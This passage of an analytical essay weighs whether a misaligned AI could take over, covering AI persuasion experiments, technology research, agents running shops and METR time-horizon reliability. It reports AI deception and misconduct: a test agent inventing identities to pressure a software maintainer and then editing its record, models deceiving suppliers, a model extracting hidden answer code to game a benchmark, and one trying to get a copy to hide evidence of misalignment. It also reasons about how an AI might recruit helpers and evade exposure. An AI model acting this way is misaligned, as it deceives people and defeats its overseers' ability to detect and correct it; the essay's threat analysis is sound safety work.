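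- Personalisation: giving the model information about the participant's views and background added about 0.4 points, and no method of doing this added more than 1.

The training result matters most here, because a misaligned AI with a copy of itself and enough conversations could probably reproduce it. The researchers also expect a better version of their method to produce larger gains.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling a model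 to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. An AI that lied deliberately would therefore face little resistance during the conversation, although somebody might check its claims afterwards.

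### How long the effects last

The evidence that would most encourage a manipulator comes from research on debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and showed no sign of recovery two months later.

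*Science* later issued an expression of concern about this paper after its authors found inconsistencies in how they had screened participants and problems with their public data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding still seems sound. The corrected dataset, which they released in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

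Effects on political opinions faded much faster. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

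People who give up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear new arguments for it, whereas anyone with a view on immigration hears about the subject every week. If so, an AI would find it hardest to keep opinions from shifting on the subjects people argue about most, which presumably include who should run the country.

### From a conversation to a country

If an AI tried to persuade all 50 million adults in a country, talking to each for 14 minutes, the conversations would take nearly 12 million hours. 10,000 copies of the AI could finish them in about seven weeks. Paying people £12 an hour to take part, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would cost about £140 million, far less than hackers stole from Bybit.

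The AI could therefore afford the campaign, but it would struggle to get people to take part. The participants in the experiments had signed up for online studies, but most of a country's population would not spend fifteen minutes discussing policy with a stranger, even for £2.80. The government would also notice. If the effect faded as it did in the experiments, it would shrink to about two points within a year. That might decide a close election, but the winner would be a human politician, who might not know that an AI had helped.

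A shift of 13 points could also mean that someone's support for a policy rises from 55 to 68 out of 100, which may not change anything they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, measured both attitudes and behaviour among 14,779 people. AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. AI can evidently get people to take small actions, but opinion experiments are a poor guide to which ones. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, whereas a takeover might require people to break the law or fight.

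A system with an existing audience would not need to recruit or pay participants. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a misaligned model behind one of them could nudge its users for years. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody seems to have tested this properly. But the nudging would be hard to hide, because anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question a thousand times and look for a slant.

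### Deceiving people and recruiting them

The clearest evidence of deception comes from an accident during the July 2026 hacking evaluation, in which agents acted against real people. One agent needed a volunteer maintainer's approval to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these false identities to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

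Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but lying to a stranger was one of the ways it tried to solve the challenge AISI had set. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. It says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often such an approach would work. As with hacking, an AI could accept a very high failure rate if almost any victim would do. But if it needed to persuade a particular general, or a particular engineer at its developer, that person might report the first clumsy attempt.

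The evidence on recruitment is thinner. The donation and petition experiments show that an AI can get strangers to do small favours for a good cause, but a helper in a takeover would have to do much more, for longer, and probably despite having doubts. An AI might recruit people more easily by paying them than by persuading them, since many people will do a job without asking who owns the company. An AI could also recruit other AIs. In the AISI incident, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

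None of these experiments tested whether an AI could build a coalition that would obey it, and persuading people in a chat would be weak evidence that it could. Soldiers and civil servants follow orders because of pay, law, habit and the expectation that everyone else will follow them too, even when they don't find the orders persuasive.

### Is there a ceiling?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until they stopped listening, so human communication could only have lasted if people were good at filtering it. Under this filtering, which he calls open vigilance, people compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Mercier thinks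 this is why propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell people what they are already inclined to accept.

The AI experiments partly support Mercier. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the conspiracy experiment with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature at a time. The effect persisted when the AI gave shorter replies, sent a single message instead of holding a dialogue, or was told to inform people rather than persuade them. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI not to use facts and arguments. People who change their minds because of good evidence are showing the vigilance Mercier describes, and this does not give an AI a general power to make them believe any claim.

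But people can only judge whether an argument seems sound. They cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes, which would explain why false claims worked about as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could also talk people into conspiracy theories. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that doesn't. Correcting the participants afterwards reversed the effect.

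Those corrections show why competing messages matter. Participants in most of these experiments heard only one side of an argument. In a real political fight, the other side would have AIs too, and much of the AI's advantage over human persuaders would disappear. A persuasive AI would do best on subjects that nobody else was paying attention to.

Persuasion also seems to be improving more slowly than hacking. The 2025 study estimated that its best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and a mostly newer group of models averaged about 13 points in the 2026 experiments. The studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is rough. Over a similar period, AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models could complete were doubling every few months.

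Distrust might set another limit, though people seem to care more about whether an AI has a hostile motive than about whether they are talking to a machine. In *Just the Facts*, the AI still had an effect when participants were told beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking works even when people take the AI for a human. In Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, chatbots succeeded even though people knew they were talking to an AI. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models lose influence when people think they are partisan. An AI that the public knew to be seeking power would presumably lose far more influence than one suspected of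 political bias.

### Trusted advisers and powerful people

An AI might avoid most of these limits by spending years gaining the trust of a few people. The persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were strangers, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. Vigilance offers less protection against this, because a good record is what a sensible person looks for in an adviser. A finance minister could end up like the managers in Sotala's example, who dare not overrule an adviser that has never been wrong.

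The AI could also learn far more about her than the models in the experiments knew about their participants. The small gains from personalisation came from facts such as a person's age, party and stated opinions. Those gains are weak evidence of what an AI could do with someone's private messages, debts and grudges, particularly if it could rehearse the conversation beforehand.

However, the AI's greatest measured advantage, presenting many facts quickly, might not help much in a minister's office. People speak far more slowly than an AI writes, so it could not overwhelm her with facts in a meeting or phone call, and an AI held to human speed only matched a good debater. That would still be impressive, especially in thousands of offices at once, but ministers deal with good debaters every day.

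A minister also has colleagues, officials and rivals who want her to listen to them instead. She could ask a different company's AI to check each claim in the advice, which would remove much of the advantage the advising AI gets from making claims faster than a person can verify them. This check would fail if the two AIs were working together, or if the first had been right for so long that she no longer bothered to check.

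## How far could technology research and making money take it?

Of the skills on Bostrom's list, technology research offers the most direct route to a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that built a sufficiently advanced weapon might defeat any number of opponents without needing a minister's trust.

The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he considers an AI that invents molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, including more of themselves. Such an AI would have its own industry, running at its own speed, and would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Yudkowsky imagined that a very fast intelligence might develop this technology about a week after solving protein folding,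 which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, and no self-copying machines followed. That is not a fair test of Yudkowsky's argument, because AlphaFold only predicts shapes and he had a vastly superhuman planner in mind. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that such machines could not work. But Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology as an illustration, and a superintelligence might find something better, which makes his argument hard to refute or confirm.

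### From an idea to a working technology

A new technology has to pass through four steps before it gives anyone power, and faster thinking helps with some much more than others:

- Design is nearly all thinking, and thousands of copies of an AI can work on it at once.
- Experiment takes less time if the AI chooses its tests well and runs many together, but cells still divide at their own rate.
- Manufacture benefits from good planning, but somebody or something has to pour the concrete, machine the parts and wait for suppliers.
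- Deployment means moving the technology to where it matters, preferably before opponents notice.

Producing a technology can cost far more than the research behind it. The Manhattan Project spent roughly nine-tenths of its money on building plants and producing material, and the nuclear monopoly it gave the United States lasted only four years.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows from economics to discuss the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more you achieve by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists things that could similarly hold back a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

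Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments and construction. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would cut the four years to about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of the time and the AI does it k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

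which comes to about 1.7 here. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a roughly tenfold gain, so the AI would have to reduce the waiting too.

He thinks it could, partly because people could have made some important discoveries much earlier. Biologists first came across CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An AI that noticed such things sooner would save years of fruitless experiments. He also expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time.

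Any remaining delay matters more in a takeover than in medicine, because opponents can use the time to discover the project, copy it or bomb it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power depends on tools and institutions as well as intelligence.

### Why mathematics runs ahead

Mathematics is almost pure design, and AI has advanced far in it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so perhaps one in eleven led to a result that the company thought worth publishing. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours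 of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

Independent mathematicians have not yet confirmed many of these results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, reports Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can't show that a result is new or important. OpenAI was more careful with a smaller set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It helped put those proofs into Lean and took responsibility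 for their correctness.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. That is a serious fault if the aim is to help mathematicians, but it would matter less to an AI that only wanted to use the result.

Mathematical statements are either true or false, so a program can often score an attempt quickly and reliably, as reinforcement learning requires. Attempts use only computing time, and a wrong proof does no damage. Laboratory work is slower and more ambiguous. An experiment may fail because the idea was wrong or because somebody contaminated a sample, and it can take a week to discover the failure and longer to find the reason. Research on AI falls somewhere between the two, since its experiments run on computers but use scarce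 chips.

### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Some biology research consists of searching through data, which AI does quickly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, found the system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. An expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

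This is the sort of oddity that Amodei thinks people overlook for decades, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic's claim is about the wider system around it.

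How much Claude worked out for itself is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched it. In a similar dispute, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, say OpenAI used their data and ideas in its claimed solution. OpenAI denies this.

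If Claude did draw on the Copenhagen work, its discovery is less impressive as science but still relevant to takeover. An AI that thousands of laboratories consult could combine unpublished findings that no single laboratory has seen together. It might then get ahead of every human team without being more inventive than the best of them.

There is less sign of progress in hands-on work, though the best evidence is more than a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without language models or the internet plus the leading models of the time.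 Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance.

The people who had the models did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. The models often gave wrong answers on one task that required specific materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

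These novices had to know what to ask and then do the lab work themselves. An AI with a serious research programme would more likely employ trained technicians and tell them what to try, much as Claude's agents chose leads for Anthropic's scientists to test. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what an AI could achieve with a good laboratory. It is better evidence that high scores on written biology tests, where models had already outperformed experts, do not carry over directly to laboratory work.

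### Running a shop

Technicians and laboratories cost money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has spent nearly two years studying how far AIs can acquire resources by running businesses, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

One of Andon Labs' first real businesses was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the two companies set up with a version of Claude in charge. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks by December 2025. One of the most effective changes was making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding an AI chief executive helped less, because it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. The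 chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

People still approved the purchases, stocked the shelves and got the AIs out of trouble. In a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. The AI shopkeeper believed the claim and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters, who also tested the system, did more damage. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

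Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 early in 2026. In September, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with an average of $15,515. Newer models do not always earn more, as Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235 and its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times Astra's result. Claude Opus 4 had passed the human baseline on an earlier, simpler version in May 2025, so whether AIs beat people at this depends on the version of the test and the people they are compared with.

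Some of the profit comes from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that more ruthless models have been more profitable in the company's tests. A misaligned AI might have the same advantage in business as in the strategy games, though real suppliers can sue.

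Results outside the simulation are much worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a real shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. After five months just over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what it spent on using Anthropic's model, before rent, wages or stock. Luna was also charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

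### Who gets the money?

If 10,000 copies of Astra each ran a real vending machine as profitably as the simulated one, they would make about $150 million a year. Hackers stole ten times as much from Bybit in a single theft. A legal vending business wouldn't prompt the investigation that a theft would, but it would need people to stock the machines.

A business also needs a legal owner. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* notes that Andon Labs formally employs the people Luna hired, and that humans reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. A rogue AI would need a person or company to sign its contracts, though such a front may be getting easier to rent. In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, telephones and banking so they can run whole companies.

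Companies earn far more by selling AI than AIs earn by running businesses. OpenAI reportedly hopes investors will value it at up to $1.4 trillion. Such figures show that customers and investors think the models' work is valuable, but they are weak evidence that a model could earn that much alone. OpenAI's income also depends on its data centres, its sales staff and its ability to go to court, and its directors decide how to spend the money.

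A misaligned model might benefit from its developer's success without handling the company's money. The company would buy more chips, run more copies of the model and connect them to more of the economy, with its customers' approval. The model would only have to influence some of those decisions, perhaps as an adviser. This seems a more promising way to control large sums than running thousands of vending machines, but the model would have to keep the company's trust throughout.

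### Could it manage without people?

Money can only buy work while there are people to do it. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though possible, and that an AI would need four things:

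- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement follows from the aim, because some people would survive the start of society's collapse, and the AI would have to keep acting against them with nobody left to run the power stations.

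However, an AI could dominate humanity without causing extinction, and could have people run the power stations and chip factories, as human rulers do. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to build its machines, using human labour.

This answers RAND's argument if the AI's control is secure, but during those years the AI would depend on the people it ruled. They could strike, sabotage the machines or cut the power. To stop them, the AI would need an obedient coalition, and no experiment has shown that an AI can build one.

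The alternative is to replace the workers first, which is a huge task. Power stations need fuel and maintenance, and chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI with a large stock of chips would have some time to replace the workers. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year without being replaced, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years, but the AI would have to keep the electricity on throughout.

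An AI therefore needs robotics only if it takes over without relying on people. Even then, it would not have to invent the robots if it could seize ones that people had built. An AI that failed in today's economy might succeed without becoming more capable if machines already ran the mines, warehouses and power stations.

The nanotechnology Yudkowsky describes would give an AI machines that serve as weapon, factory and workforce. Without a technology like that, the AI would need a separate way to get each.

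## Could it carry out a long plan without a fatal error?

An AI that had to get money, weapons and a workforce separately would need a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps. It could be good at each step and still fail, because a long plan gives it many chances to make a mistake.

If any error ruins the plan and errors are independent, an AI that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability p^n. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish a 100-step plan 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

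Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this argument against language models. They write one word fragment at a time, and each fragment has some chance of leading away from any acceptable answer, so he expects long answers to go wrong almost inevitably. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model never recovers from a mistake, and models can sometimes notice and correct one.

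### Time horizons and half-lives

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in 2025. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. AI agents then attempt each task about six times. METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

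METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, since an AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that compounding errors explain these curves. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. If h is its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

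2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

The table below compares this prediction with METR's measurements. The figures for the newer set of tasks come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the older 50 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

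| Model | METR's task set | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | old | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 4 hours 50 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | new | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | new | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

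The half-life model roughly fits the oldest system, but its predictions are too optimistic for all the others. The measurements are rough, and for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks the plausible range of 21 to 105 minutes includes the prediction, but every error is in the same direction.

### Why the half-life model fails

One explanation is that AIs fail most often early in a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve by replacing t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. He found that k was about 0.6 for AIs and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

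For a task ten times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the old model gives a 0.1 per cent chance of success. With k at 0.6 the chance is about 6 per cent, and with the human value of k it is about 20 per cent. Long plans therefore look more likely to succeed than the old model implies, but high reliability looks harder to reach. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would be 99 per cent reliable on tasks of about ten minutes under the old model, but only on tasks of well under a minute with k at 0.6. Ord calls these 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain", because METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts them about 20 times higher.

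Part of the gap may come from measurement error. METR (2026) thinks that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people makes 80 per cent horizons too low and the best models' 50 per cent horizons too high. Its rough corrections would cut the 50 per cent figure by 30 per cent and raise the 80 per cent figure by 20 per cent. For Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, the predicted 80 per cent horizon would then be 65 minutes and the measured one 32. But METR cannot rule out a 60 per cent cut and a 50 per cent rise, which would give 37 and 40 minutes and remove the gap.

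The apparent fall in the failure rate could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI fails at a low, constant rate on some tasks and at a high, constant rate on others. As the tasks get longer, it soon fails nearly all of the hard ones, so its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones and its overall success rate declines more slowly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of METR's type cannot rule this out whenever the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it is in every row of the table except the first.

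Repeated attempts help show whether an AI fails at random or consistently fails particular tasks. If it has an even chance on every task of a given length, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both attempts will succeed half the time. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

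Using this kind of agreement, Zhao finds that the results of five leading models on the old tasks don't fit a failure rate that falls during a task. The analysis depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on the newer tasks the answer changes with how METR obtained the human times. But if Zhao is right, many failures on long tasks happen because the AI can't do something the task requires, not because of random slips.

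An AI that could reliably do every step of a takeover plan would have little trouble with compounding errors, however long the plan was. But if it were unable to do one of the steps, repeated attempts would not help, and it might not find out until it reached that step.

### How long are the horizons now?

METR is running out of tasks difficult enough to measure the strongest models. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. When a model solves most of those, few failures remain to show where its limit is. Opus 4.6's time horizon is estimated at 12 hours, but the plausible range is about 5 to 61 hours. In May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

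The next problem was cheating. METR (2026) detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three values for its 50 per cent horizon:

- 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours, if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours
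- more than 270 hours, if cheating counts as success

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first comes from its standard method, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. The last mostly reflects loopholes in the tests, and a takeover plan would have different loopholes, if any.

The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task-completion times barely changed the doubling time, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

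On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the length TakeOverBench set as its 100 per cent mark for autonomy.

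That match is less alarming than it sounds, because the mark was a guess and models do worse on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons also vary by subject, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

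AI agents also do worse on real work inside AI companies than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about four hours.

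Some of this difference arises because METR's human testers were new to each task, and an experienced employee would have finished sooner. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. An AI following its own plan would not face ambiguous requests, but it would still face faulty tools and people who had not agreed to help.

### Checking and trying again

People are not very reliable on long tasks either. Ord notes that human testers in METR's original data succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks. People can still complete a ten-year bridge project because they divide the work, inspect it and redo what is wrong.

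An AI is much more likely to complete a long plan if it can check its work and retry failed steps. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and has only one try at each, it will complete 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. Suppose instead that it can try each step up to three times, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker tells it when it has succeeded. The chance that all three tries fail is 0.1³, or 0.001, so it completes each step 99.9 per cent of the time and all 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time.

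A slightly worse checker undoes much of this. If the checker misses one error in ten, reliability per step is about 0.988 and the chance of finishing 100 steps drops to 31 per cent. Software often comes with good checks, but an AI would have to rely on its own judgement to tell whether an official believed its story.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A system would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50 per cent chance of getting them all right.

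MAKER treated each move as a separate small task. It asked for the next move several times and accepted an answer once that answer had a clear lead in votes. If a model gets a move right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong answer will get three votes ahead of the right one only about once in a billion moves. A few moves took many more votes than the rest, a sign that the errors were not entirely independent. Voting will select a wrong move if most copies make the same mistake.

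The puzzle is ideal for this method because it divides into a million tiny steps, and a simple rule gives the correct move every time. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so it would not count the puzzle as a long task. Its example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. Nobody could list the steps of that repair in advance, and a takeover would be more like the repair than the puzzle.

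Voting removes random errors but keeps consistent ones, so it matters which kind AIs make. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which differs. Across all the tasks and leading models they measured, the share of error due to variance rose the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, so they doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

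The failures of a single agent left to run for years would look more like confusion than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which is some reassurance. But confusion is also easier for a group of copies to fix, since copies that go wrong in different ways can outvote one another's mistakes. The copies would still fail if none of them could find the right answer. For example, the GPT-5 agents that failed every attempt at a task may well have failed in a different way each time.

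### Errors that can't be undone

Trying again helps only if the failed attempt does no lasting damage. An AI can fix a faulty program before anyone sees it, but if it accidentally sends its plans to the company's security team, a second email won't undo the disclosure.

Suppose each step of a plan carries a 0.5 per cent risk of exposure, and exposure ends the plan. The AI would get through 500 steps undetected with probability 0.995^500, or about 8 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 4,700 per step. Extra copies would speed up the ordinary work, but each one that deals with the outside world could expose the plan. If 100 copies each took 500 such steps, the risk per step would have to be below about one in 470,000 for the same 90 per cent chance.

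These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that exposure is always fatal. If only one exposure in ten were fatal, the 500-step plan would succeed 78 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent. Developers see so much odd behaviour that they may treat an early sign of a plot as one more fault to correct. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and the company still released the model.

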